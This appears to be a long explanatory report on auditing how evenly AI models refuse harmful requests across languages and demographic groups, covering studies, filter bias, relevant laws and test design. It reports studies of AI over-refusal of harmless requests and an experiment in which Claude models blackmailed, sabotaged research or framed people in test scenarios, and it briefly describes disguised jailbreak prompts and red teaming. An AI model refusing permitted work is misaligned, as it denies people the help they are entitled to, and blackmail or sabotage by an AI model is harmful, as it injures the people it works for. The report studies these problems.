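An audit that only counts refusals would miss much of the loss in helpfulness. On two of the three sets of harmless requests, the original models refused only slightly more often than the copies. The judge mostly preferred answers that were more practical or covered more of the question.

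### Training refusals in several languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) directly tested how far refusal training carries over between languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that had largely stopped refusing, then trained them on examples in different sets of European languages. The table shows the average rate of harmful responses in six lower-resource languages: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

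| Training languages | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0 | 58.99% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.29% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.85% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.89% | 2.86% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 5.98% | 0.77% |

Training in English eliminated 87 percent of the larger model's harmful responses in languages absent from the training data. The remaining rate of harmful responses varied by language and was 2.1 percent in Polish and 19.8 percent in Slovenian.

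Krasnodębska and colleagues found that adding languages helped the larger model further, but their full training set also contained 12 times as many examples as the English one. They would need to train on equal numbers of examples to tell whether the added languages or the extra examples made the difference.

The smaller model did better when trained on English alone than on all twelve languages, but English-only training also made it answer in the wrong language much more often. The share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still withholds the harmful content, but a model that answers Czech speakers in English is less useful to them.

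Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Protection spread most easily between related languages. After training in Spanish, the rate of harmful responses was 1.9 percent in Portuguese but 23.8 percent in Latvian. After training in Latvian, the rate was 35.0 percent in English and 8.1 percent in Latvian, slightly worse than the 6.2 percent in Latvian after training in English. A developer who patches a model only in Latvian could therefore leave English speakers exposed to harmful responses, even though a patch in English may protect Latvian speakers fairly well.

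### Differences that only look like safety

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested a more capable commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English and four other languages spoken in Nigeria. The refusal rate was about 90 percent in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. Several factors besides language could have contributed to the drop.

The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages used folklore, history or fiction to frame the same aims. Faruna writes that Gemini also refuses requests framed this way at high rates in English, but gives no figures, so the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of framing. The program that labeled the responses mainly searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have counted a refusal written in Hausa as compliance.

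Each language also had only 14 requests. If Gemini refused 13 in English and 5 in Igala, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004 by Fisher's exact test). If it refused 8 in Yoruba, the p-value for the difference from English would be about 0.08. The ranking of the four languages is even less certain. Faruna documents harmful answers in all four languages, so the weakness is real, but its size is unclear.

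Models in these tests often fail to understand the request. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that unstable writing in some languages can make a language failure look like a safety failure. The native speakers who read responses for Oppong and colleagues found constant repetition, corrupted Amharic script and, in Twi, unprompted Bible verses. But Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so poor comprehension does not explain every failure.

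A made-up test of 100 harmful requests per language shows how much the labels matter:

| Response | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 50 |
| Harmful answer | 10 | 15 |
| Unusable answer | 0 | 35 |

The refusal gap between English and the second language is 40 percentage points, but the gap in harmful compliance is only 5 because many of the second-language answers are unusable. Among usable responses, 23 percent (15 of 65) are harmful in the second language, compared with 10 percent in English. If the next version of the model improves at writing the language but not at recognizing harm, harmful answers will become more common. Auditors should count unusable answers separately and ask harmless questions in the same language to check whether the model understands it.

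Translation can distort the requests as well. A bad translation may turn a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one, and answering it is not a safety failure. Ivanova checked her machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than native knowledge of the languages tested, and was least confident about Bashkir. Translating responses back into English for labeling, as Wang and colleagues did, can introduce further errors, and judge models may be less accurate in some languages.

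Even a perfect translation covers only one way of writing a language. Yong and colleagues point out that some people mix languages within a sentence or write in Arabizi, informal Arabic in Latin letters and numerals. A model that is safe in textbook Arabic may not be safe for people who type Arabic this way on their phones. Dialect matters within English too, as the earlier experiment with African American Vernacular English showed.

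A model can refuse harmful requests reliably but in the wrong language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request, and Krasnodębska and colleagues measured harmful response rates of at most 2 percent. A Polish speaker who knows no English might not understand that refusal. Searching for English phrases to detect refusals would give this model a high score and could give a lower score to a model that refuses just as reliably in Polish.

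### Gaps between target groups within a language

Far less is known about whether models protect some groups better than others in languages other than English. The most direct evidence is the Portuguese half of MiJaBench, where the gaps between groups are smaller than in English but the ranking of groups is similar. The other studies mostly report one rate per language for a mixture of crimes, weapons, hate and other harms. One of Ivanova's published example prompts is a request for a xenophobic speech against an unnamed "specific ethnic group", so the result can't show whether the model would treat Russians and Uzbeks differently in Tajik.

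A small gap between groups in a poorly protected language would not be very reassuring, because the gap could widen as protection improves, as it did in English in the larger Qwen 3 models.

A translated benchmark that was built around American minorities may also omit the ethnic or religious groups that people attack in Nigeria or Tajikistan. To find out whether a patch meant to protect women also works in Hausa, an auditor would have to write requests about women and men in Hausa, have native speakers check that they are equally harmful, and run them on the model before and after the patch.

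## Whether training on some groups protects others

Refusal training can protect a group that the training examples leave out. In the most direct experiment, a small model's resistance to attacks on Native Americans more than doubled, even though none of its new training examples concerned them. However, the experiment included no harmless requests, so the model may have become more likely to refuse any request. Studies of training data and filters also find that many systems react to the names of groups, which could limit how much a fix for one group protects others.

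### Two explanations of uneven coverage

One explanation is that models learn cues tied to particular groups. If safety training contains many refused attacks on Black people and few on disabled people, a model can do well in training by reacting to names, slurs and stereotypes associated with Black people. Those cues don't help it recognize attacks on groups that rarely appeared in training.

The other explanation is that models learn a general idea of harm but apply different thresholds to different groups. Suppose a model in effect rates the harmfulness of each request from 0 to 10. It refuses requests that attack Black people at a rating of 4 or higher, but refuses requests that attack disabled people only at 7 or higher. It would refuse a request rated 8 that attacked either group, but would refuse one rated 5 only if it attacked Black people.

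Researchers can compare these explanations with a held-out group, a group they leave out of training to test whether protection transfers to it. A third possibility, that training simply makes the model refuse more of everything, has to be part of the comparison:

| What the model learned | Harmful requests about trained groups | Harmful requests about the held-out group | Harmless requests about the held-out group |
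|---|---|---|---|
| Cues tied to the trained groups | More refusals | Little change | Little change |
| A general idea of harm | More refusals | More refusals | Little change |
| To refuse more of everything | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals |

Training on some groups can increase protection for others without making it equal. If training raised the example model's harm rating for every attack by 2 points, an attack first rated 5 would now reach the threshold for both groups, but an attack first rated 3 would still reach it only for Black people.

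The gaps in existing models fit either explanation, but the results for Llama-3.3-70B favor the one based on thresholds. Its large gap between Black people and people with physical disabilities appeared only with disguised prompts, and a model that had learned nothing about attacks on disabled people should have failed on the plain prompts too.

### The held-out-group experiment

Brito and colleagues ran the experiment with MiJaBench prompts on a Llama model with about one billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one labeled better and the other worse. For each pair, the method calculates:

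log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. Training increases this number, so the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Training includes no explanation of why one response is better.

In this experiment, the worse response was the Llama model's own harmful answer, and the better one was a refusal by Google's Gemini. Brito and colleagues removed every prompt about Native Americans from the training data, then tested the trained model on about 2,000 of them. Harmful responses fell from 68 to 27 percent (the defense rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73). With this many prompts, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop.

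The result rules out the strictest version of the cue explanation, in which a model protects only the groups named in its training. It does not rule out a looser version, in which the model reacts to the name of any ethnic minority. The model could have learned this because the English part of MiJaBench covers 12 other groups, including Black people, Latinos, Mexicans and Asians. Such a model would protect Native Americans but not disabled people or men. Removing every ethnic group from training would be a harder test. Training only on attacks on women and testing on men would better resemble what happens when a developer responds to a scandal.

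The prompts are also similar apart from their targets. The same language model wrote all of them, using four kinds of disguise and 21 kinds of scenario, under instructions to treat the prejudice as an established fact. The trained model might recognize this style and refuse whatever the target. To partly address this problem, Brito and colleagues ran a second experiment that left the kind of disguise the model handled worst out of the training data. The model's defense rate on those prompts still rose from 0.06 to 0.39, so it had learned more than to recognize particular disguises. But the training data still covered the usual groups, so a model that reacted only to their names would also have improved. A test that left out both a group and a disguise would be more convincing.

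The lack of harmless requests is a more serious limitation, which Brito and colleagues acknowledge. The better response in every pair was a refusal, so the training never rewarded the model for fulfilling a request. Suppose a tester had also asked 100 harmless questions about Native American history, and the original model had refused 5 of them. If the trained model refused 8, it would have learned to recognize attacks much better while refusing only a few more harmless questions. If it refused 60, it would mostly have learned to refuse. The defense rate of 0.73 could occur in either case.

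The result could also reflect damage to the model's other abilities, because the judge models counted a response as safe even if it only changed the subject.

Brito and colleagues don't report how much protection the trained groups gained. If those groups' defense rates reached 0.75, nearly all of the benefit carried over to Native Americans, but if they reached 0.98, the training left Native Americans 25 points behind. The experiment shows that refusals can spread to a new group, but it doesn't show that they spread equally or that the model still helps people who ask about that group for ordinary reasons.

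### Narrow and general safety training

Research on other kinds of misbehavior suggests that transfer depends on what the training examples contain. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then trained it further on several sets of examples. The table measures the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

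| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

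Training the model on thousands of examples of the right behavior in very similar situations helped surprisingly little. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. Training on advice worked as well as the largest set of examples with a small fraction of the text, even though the user, not the AI, faced the difficult situation.

The larger difference appeared in separate automated audits of other kinds of misbehavior. Training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best. Similarly, Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

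The advice examples differ from the others in both setting and content, but changing the setting alone was not enough. To produce the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When they skipped this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent, barely better than with no additional training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

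Kutasov and colleagues varied the situation, not the victim's identity, so they did not test whether protection transfers between demographic groups. Their results do suggest that patching a model with thousands of refused requests to undress women may work very well on similar requests but improve little for men. Examples that explain how such pictures humiliate the person shown might carry over better, because the reason applies to anyone. Testing this would require training a model each way and comparing the results for men.

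Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, also writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Earlier training can also affect how widely a model applies the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical further training, and found that they could end up with different values. Two developers could therefore apply the same patch and get different coverage.

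Training aimed at a specific problem can have broader effects, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. The agents tried to improve results on several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged fixes that suited only one. Testing a patch on several groups during development might help it generalize in the same way, but this study did not examine demographic groups either.

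### How identity words become associated with harm

A model or filter can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of harm if the name appears mostly in hateful examples. Suppose that 80 of 100 training sentences about group A are hateful, but only 20 of 100 about group B. A simple classifier starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a new sentence about A is hateful, and 1 to 4 for a sentence about B. It then multiplies these odds by the evidence from the rest of the sentence. These are the resulting probabilities that the sentence is hateful:

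| Rest of the sentence | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Favors "harmless" by 3 to 1 | 57% | 8% |
| Favors "hateful" by 3 to 1 | 92% | 43% |

If the classifier blocks anything above 50 percent, it will block the harmless sentence about A and allow the hateful one about B. The imbalance causes both over-refusal for A and weak protection for B. Adding hateful examples about B would help correct the weak protection, but only harmless examples about A would correct the over-refusal.

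People who label training data can add to the problem by rating ordinary mentions of a group as offensive. Word lists can do the same because they ignore context.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited two kinds of automated systems using English sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Four were pretraining filters, which remove undesirable text before a model learns from it. The other three were safety filters. The table gives the share of sentences that the safety filters and one pretraining filter, a list of sexual terms known as the Shutterstock list, flagged:

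| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Shutterstock list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |

All four flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often, but one filter, a list of slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

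These rates cover only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, so they don't show which group's ordinary mentions the filters flag more often across the web as a whole. Suppose a sample has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the filters together flag 1,000 sentences about the first group and 200 about the second. If one filter flagged 500 of those 1,000 and 150 of those 200, its rates among flagged sentences would be 50 and 75 percent. Its rates among all sentences would be 5 and 1.5 percent, so it would flag sentences about the first group more often.

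The sentences about different groups also differ in content. Web pages may sexualize women more often than men, so a filter for sexual material could flag more sentences about women even if the word "woman" had no effect. A similar difference probably explains the most extreme result, in which the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3 percent of sentences that mentioned Central Americans and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9 percent. The list only looks for sexual terms, so nearly all of these sentences must have contained one. The sample may have consisted largely of sexual advertisements or repeated text, so the nationality may not have mattered.

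Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those flagged by the pretraining filters and 91.3 percent of those flagged by the safety filters. One sentence they would have kept came from a review that mentioned an African-American drag queen. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are not general error rates. The students also judged whether a text should stay in a training collection, while safety filters judge conversations. Still, the students' judgments support the view that many flags rest on superficial features.

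The four pretraining filters also let through text they should arguably have caught. MD-Judge classified 2,948 of the sentences that passed all four as toxic or demeaning.

If pretraining filters remove many harmless sentences about transgender people, the model learns from fewer ordinary uses of the word "transgender". This could strengthen the association between the word and harm, though the audit did not involve training any models to test that. Stranisci and colleagues also cite Dodge and colleagues, who found that blocklists removed non-pornographic text by queer people and sex educators.

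These audits concern web text and filters, not the examples that teach a model to refuse. Those examples are harder to audit because the datasets often do not record which group a request targets. Brito and colleagues point out that well-known safety datasets sort requests by type of harm and put attacks on all groups under labels such as "hate speech". An audit would have to label the targets, then count, for each group, the harmful requests, the harmless requests, and the preferred responses that are refusals.

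### Refusals to clean up hate speech

Requests to remove the hatred from a text are a useful test of how models respond to identity words. The text is offensive, but the user wants a less harmful version, so a model that based its response on the request's likely effect would comply with it regardless of which group the text attacked.

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models such requests, using about 47,000 English texts from three collections. The models fully or partly refused between 3 and 32 percent of the requests, depending on the model and the collection.

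Refusals were most common in HateXplain, the collection with the most names of social groups. Mixtral, for example, refused 32.5 percent of its texts but only 3.7 percent of those in the ParaDetox collection. Swear words don't explain the difference, because they appeared in only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain texts, compared with about 60 percent of the refused ParaDetox texts. An automatic classifier also gave the refused HateXplain texts lower toxicity scores than the refused texts from the other collections. Group names may have triggered many of the refusals, but the collections also differ in other ways.

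Im and colleagues compared the kinds of groups with a ratio:

share of refused texts about the group / share of all texts about the group

A value of 1 means that texts about the group appear among the refusals as often as expected. The average was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.99 for disability and other aspects of ability, and 0.81 for gender and sex. At these ratios, a model that refused 10 percent of all texts would refuse about 16 percent of those about nationality and 8 percent of those about gender and sex.

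Like the MiJaBench comparisons, the ratio does not adjust for how hateful the texts are. Within each collection, models tended to refuse the more toxic texts, so part of the gap could be because the insults about nationality were more toxic.

Another of their experiments changed the wording while keeping the meaning roughly constant. They translated English texts into Chinese, had a model clean up the Chinese versions, and translated the results back into English. False refusals fell from 11.78 to 1.09 percent. The groups and accusations stayed the same, so the models were probably reacting partly to particular English words, although weaker safety training in Chinese would have a similar effect.

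The low ratio for gender fits the finding that models often miss abuse of women. If words for women trigger fewer refusals overall, users get more help cleaning up misogynistic text and may also get more help writing it. The low ratio doesn't contradict the audit of filters, because that audit compared women with men, while Im and colleagues compared gender with categories such as nationality and religion.

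### Biases that refusals hide

Refusal training can also stop a model from expressing a prejudice without removing it. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi et al., 2025) tested this with the Silenced Bias Benchmark, which asks a model to choose which of ten groups is most likely to fit a description. The descriptions include negative ones (a healthcare scammer), positive ones (a strong job candidate) and neutral ones (a person who drinks water). The benchmark's 4,800 questions cover every combination of 30 descriptions, 16 demographic categories and ten wordings.

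The researchers tested ten openly available models, many of which usually declined to choose. They then suppressed the internal signal associated with refusal, the kind other researchers used to compare refusals across languages. The share of questions with a valid answer rose from 17.8 to 99.3 percent in Llama-2-13B and from 12.9 to 94.3 percent in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

If the answers had been evenly distributed across the ten options, each group would have been chosen 10 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B chose Black people as the most likely reoffenders about 56 percent of the time and Americans as the strongest job candidates about 91 percent of the time. The Qwen model disproportionately associated Muslims with terrorism. Someone who counted only refusals could have concluded that such a model treated all groups alike.

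Suppressing refusals might itself create the bias, so Himelstein and colleagues checked this with BBQ, an established test of social stereotypes that lets models answer that they can't tell. Suppressing refusals in Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its bias scores. The score for physical appearance, for example, went from 15.51 to 15.13. This makes it less likely that the intervention created the preferences, although BBQ uses different questions and the check covered only one model.

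The size of the bias is less certain because the questions force a choice. If a model assigns one group a slightly higher probability of fitting a description than the other nine, and always gives its most probable answer, it will name that group every time, making a tiny preference look absolute. An even distribution is also a debatable standard for questions about nationality or income, where real differences may exist. Himelstein and colleagues suggest comparing the answers with distributions that take context into account.

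Other models show a similar pattern. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared 30 models on more than a million prompts and found that training models to follow instructions mainly made them abstain from answering.

Declining to answer still helps a person whom the model would otherwise have called a likely criminal. But the model's association between that person's group and crime could affect tasks that trigger no refusal, such as ranking job applicants, though the benchmark did not test this. A model can also refuse every direct question about two groups, giving them identical refusal rates, even though the answers it would otherwise give strongly favor one. If a new wording or a change to the model then stops the refusals, the less favored group will be more exposed.

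## Choosing the standard and the test cases

Whether a gap in refusals between groups is a fault depends on how the system should treat them. An auditor could require equal refusal of equivalent requests, stronger protection where the harm is greater, or compliance with the developer's written policy or the law. The policy is usually the best guide to what a system should refuse, and equal refusal is the best default for judging how evenly it does so. The auditor has to select test cases carefully, because one sentence of the policy can cover thousands of combinations of harm, group and language.

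### Three standards

Equal refusal is the easiest standard to test. The auditor changes only the target's group and compares the results, without ranking anyone's suffering. Equal refusal also fits the individual victim's position, since a man whose colleagues pass around a fake nude picture of him isn't helped by the fact that this happens to women more often.

Deciding which requests are equivalent is difficult. An auditor who uses identical wording for every group may demand protection that nobody needs, such as refusals to remove a man's shirt, and may miss abuse that only one group suffers, such as requests to remove a hijab.

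The case for protecting some groups more strongly depends on how often people attack them and how much harm each attack does. Suppose users request 900 sexualized pictures of women and 100 of men, and the system wrongly fulfills 10 percent of each. The failure rates are equal, but the system produces 90 pictures of women and 10 of men. Halving the failure rate for women would prevent 45 pictures, while halving it for men would prevent five. A developer with time for only one of these fixes should choose the one for women.

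Developers rarely face such a choice, though, because a rule about "people" is about as easy to write as a rule about "women". Estimates of harm also come largely from reported cases, so this standard tends to favor groups whose abuse is publicized over groups whose abuse nobody has counted. The standard is a good reason to fix the most common abuse first and test for it most thoroughly, but not to leave other people exposed.

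An auditor who applies the developer's own policy doesn't have to defend any theory of equality. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the content policy for one of the models tested, a policy that draws on Google's published rules. It prohibits "content that promotes or encourages hatred" and content with unfair effects on people, particularly effects related to protected characteristics. Like X's January rule about "real people", these rules don't name any group. A model that refuses to write hateful material about Jews but writes it about disabled people breaks such a policy.

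The weakness of this standard is that a developer could improve its audit results by narrowing its own rules. An audit could instead use the law, which a developer can't rewrite, but laws differ between countries and cover only some of the abuse that a system should refuse.

### Laws on intimate images

These laws mostly protect everyone, but several define nudity differently for women and men. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish a realistic fake intimate image of an "identifiable individual" without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm and certain other conditions hold. If the victim is under 18, the offense depends on the publisher's intent instead of consent and harm, and the maximum prison sentence rises from two years to three. The offense does not otherwise depend on who the victim is.

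However, the Act takes its definition of an intimate image from the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, which includes the "post-pubescent female nipple". A realistic fake of a topless woman can therefore fall under the Act while a similar fake of a man does not. An ordinary picture of either in swimwear falls outside it. The Act also punishes publishing such images, not creating them, so it is a poor guide to what an image generator should refuse.

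The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that if a system has other intended uses, the ban applies to its provider only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

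The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose and scope, list refusal training among the possible safeguards and call for measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the abuse. They describe the abuse as violence against individuals, "in particular women", but the ban covers everyone. A provider whose filter protected women but not men would therefore have trouble defending the filter.

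Since February 6, 2026, the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has made it an offense in England and Wales to create or request a fake intimate image of another adult without consent. The definition, in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, covers images of people wearing only underwear and does not mention the victim's sex. A newer provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offense to make or supply tools for producing such images "of a person". *Child sexual abuse image-generators* separately covers tools for producing sexual abuse images of children.

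Australia's definition depends most on the victim's group. eSafety (2025), the country's online safety regulator, explains that breasts count if the person identifies as female, transgender or intersex. The Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab recommended clarifying how the definition applies to transgender and intersex people who do not identify as female. The definition also covers people shown without religious or cultural attire that they normally wear in public, which comes closest to covering the hijab edits that X's rules omit. But the picture must also show circumstances in which people would expect privacy, so a fake image of a woman bareheaded in the street may not qualify.

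| Law | What it covers | Where the victim's group matters | Does underwear count as intimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Publishing | Age, female nipples | No |
| European Union | AI systems and their use | Female breasts, separate ban for child abuse material | No, if it covers the intimate parts |
| England and Wales | Creating or requesting | Separate offenses for images of children | Yes |
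| Australia | Images under the regulator's scheme | Gender identity, religious or cultural attire | Yes, over the genital or anal area |

An audit that used the American definition would accept a system that refused to make women topless in pictures but agreed to do so for men, while an audit of equal refusal would record a large gap. Using a law as the standard can also encourage over-refusal. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, agrees that such images are a "gendered harm" but argues that the Act's rules for removing them from websites amount to mass censorship. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by also testing lawful pictures.

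### How equal rates can mislead

A system can treat groups equally by protecting all of them badly. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, tested four hate speech filters with sentences that were identical except for the name of one of seven groups. Two were versions of the language model BERT, which the researchers trained on different collections of tweets. The others were commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table summarizes their accuracy by group, then gives their results for all hateful and harmless cases:

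| Filter | Worst group's accuracy | Largest gap | Standard deviation | Hateful cases caught | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first version | 34.9% (women) | 39.0 points | 12.7 points | 75.5% | 36.0% |
| BERT, second version | 37.1% (disabled people) | 37.2 points | 12.9 points | 65.5% | 48.5% |
| Perspective | 79.6% (Muslims) | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | 89.5% | 48.2% |
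| SiftNinja | 23.0% (women, disabled people) | 4.6 points | 1.7 points | 9.0% | 86.6% |

SiftNinja treated the groups almost equally, but it missed 91 percent of the hateful cases. Perspective treated them even more equally and caught most of the hateful cases, but it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. A developer could close a refusal gap in the same ways, by weakening the protection of women to match that of men or by refusing nearly every request that mentions a person.

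The largest gap is easy to explain, but it depends on only two groups and tends to grow as an auditor adds more groups. With 100 requests per group and a true refusal rate of 80 percent for everyone, chance alone produces an average gap of about 4.5 points between two groups and about 13 points between the highest and lowest of 12 groups.

The standard deviation uses every group's result, but it can hide one badly protected group among many others. If a system refuses 90 percent of attacks on one group and 50 percent on another, the standard deviation is 20 points. Adding ten more groups at 90 percent lowers it to about 11 points, although the group at 50 percent is no safer. The standard deviation also doesn't show which groups are poorly protected. The two BERT filters had nearly the same standard deviation, but in the first only women were far below the rest, while the second did worst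 on disabled people and also poorly on women and immigrants.

The highest harmful compliance rate for any group is the best single summary of protection because a developer can't lower it by protecting other groups less. A developer could still lower it by refusing everything, so auditors should also report the highest over-refusal rate for any group. They should publish both rates for every group so that readers can see where the gaps are.

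### From a policy sentence to a grid

A rule against content that encourages hatred doesn't specify the form of the hatred, its target, the language or the medium. An auditor has to supply these, and each combination becomes a cell in the test plan. A fairly modest plan might look like this:

| Factor | Levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 8 | Demeaning joke, stereotype, threat, call for exclusion |
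| Target group | 12 | Women, men, Muslims, disabled people |
| Target's age | 6 | Child, teenager, adult under 30, adult over 75 |
| Language | 10 | English, Portuguese, Hausa |
| Medium | 3 | Text, image, speech |

The full plan has 8 × 12 × 6 × 10 × 3 = 17,280 cells. Leaving out a factor makes the plan smaller but doesn't remove the risk. An audit that tested every harm, group and age, but only in English text, would cover 576 cells, or about 3 percent of the total.

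The way each factor is divided also affects what an audit can find. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must divide a continuous factor such as age into a limited number of values. If the oldest band begins at 50, the audit may reveal little about people in their eighties. The audit also needs to state the age in several ways for each band, as the test of Meta's image system showed.

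Some cells will make no sense, and the law forbids testing others. An auditor should disclose these exclusions, since readers could otherwise mistake an untested cell for a safe one.

HateCheck offers a way to choose the levels of the harm factor. Röttger and colleagues used earlier research and interviews to list 59 abilities that a filter might need, then wrote functional tests for 29 of them, one per ability. Eighteen of the tests cover hateful expressions, such as threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question and hate disguised by misspelling. A filter's overall score can hide a failure on any one of these. The researchers generated most of the 3,728 final cases from templates, so each group has nearly the same test cases.

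The test cases exclude humor because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. This kept the labels clear, and at least four of five annotators confirmed nearly every case. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, models showed some of their largest gaps on jokes, so an auditor who tested only undisputed cases could miss a serious weakness.

A list of harms may not transfer neatly to another language either. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of them lack direct equivalents in those languages. It also adapts the misspelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Including every harm in every language would have produced test cases that no native speaker would write.

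### Covering pairs instead of every cell

Software testers often have too many combinations to try, so they use a covering design, a smaller set of tests that includes every combination of any two factors' values. In this plan, each target group would appear at least once in each language, each language at least once with each harm, and so on. Each test can include only one of the 120 pairings of 12 groups and 10 languages, so the design needs at least 120 tests. Covering every combination of three factors would take at least 12 × 10 × 8 = 960 tests.

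*A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) gives an example with five features of a word processor. The features have 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 settings, which makes 72 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair of settings from different features. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate such sets of tests, including ACTS and PICT.

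The saving depends on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures arise from interactions between only a few factors. If a model fails whenever someone asks for a threat in Hausa, whoever the target is, a pairwise design will include that combination. If it fails only for threats in Hausa against disabled people, the design may miss it.

The guarantee also depends on how the auditor defines the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, shows that splitting one factor into two permits a smaller set of tests but weakens the pairwise guarantee. If "Black women" is a single value of the target factor, a pairwise design must include a test about Black women in every language. If race and gender are separate factors, the design must include a test about Black women in at least one language, but its only test about Black people in Hausa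 could be about men.

Auditors can measure coverage as the share of possible pairs that a test set contains. The example plan has 584 pairs, and even a complete audit of English text would cover only 269 of them, or 46 percent. But a high share does not mean that the tests are good. In earlier research on neural networks, higher coverage did not always improve defect detection, so *M$^3$-Test* evaluates a set of tests by the failures it exposes.

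The main problem with a minimal design is that a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. One test per cell gives a rate of either 0 or 100 percent. If a model complies harmfully in 30 percent of attempts, a single test will miss the weakness 70 percent of the time. Even testing all 17,280 cells once would not give a reliable rate for any single cell, though it would give each target group 1,440 results that the auditor could average.

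With only 120 tests, each group would get about ten, and the standard error of a 50 percent refusal rate would be 16 percentage points. The groups would also face different mixtures of harms and ages, which could produce a gap between women and men.

For measuring gaps, it is better to build the covering design from the other four factors, which takes at least 10 × 8 = 80 tests, and run each test with all 12 target groups. The 960 requests cover every pair of factor values and give each group the same 80 situations, so requests that differ only in the group form counterfactual pairs. The number of further repetitions depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect.

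### Human testers with assigned targets

Fixed requests can't show how a system behaves over a long conversation. Developers test that with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Red teamers who choose their own approach often return to familiar or easy targets, so even a large exercise can leave some demographic groups untested.

To spread the effort more evenly, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave each red teamer randomly generated instructions with up to five parameters. These were the rule to break, how forcefully to try, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red teamer's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. The groups were four races, three genders, and each race combined with "male" or "female". In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with the model, averaging about 16 turns each.

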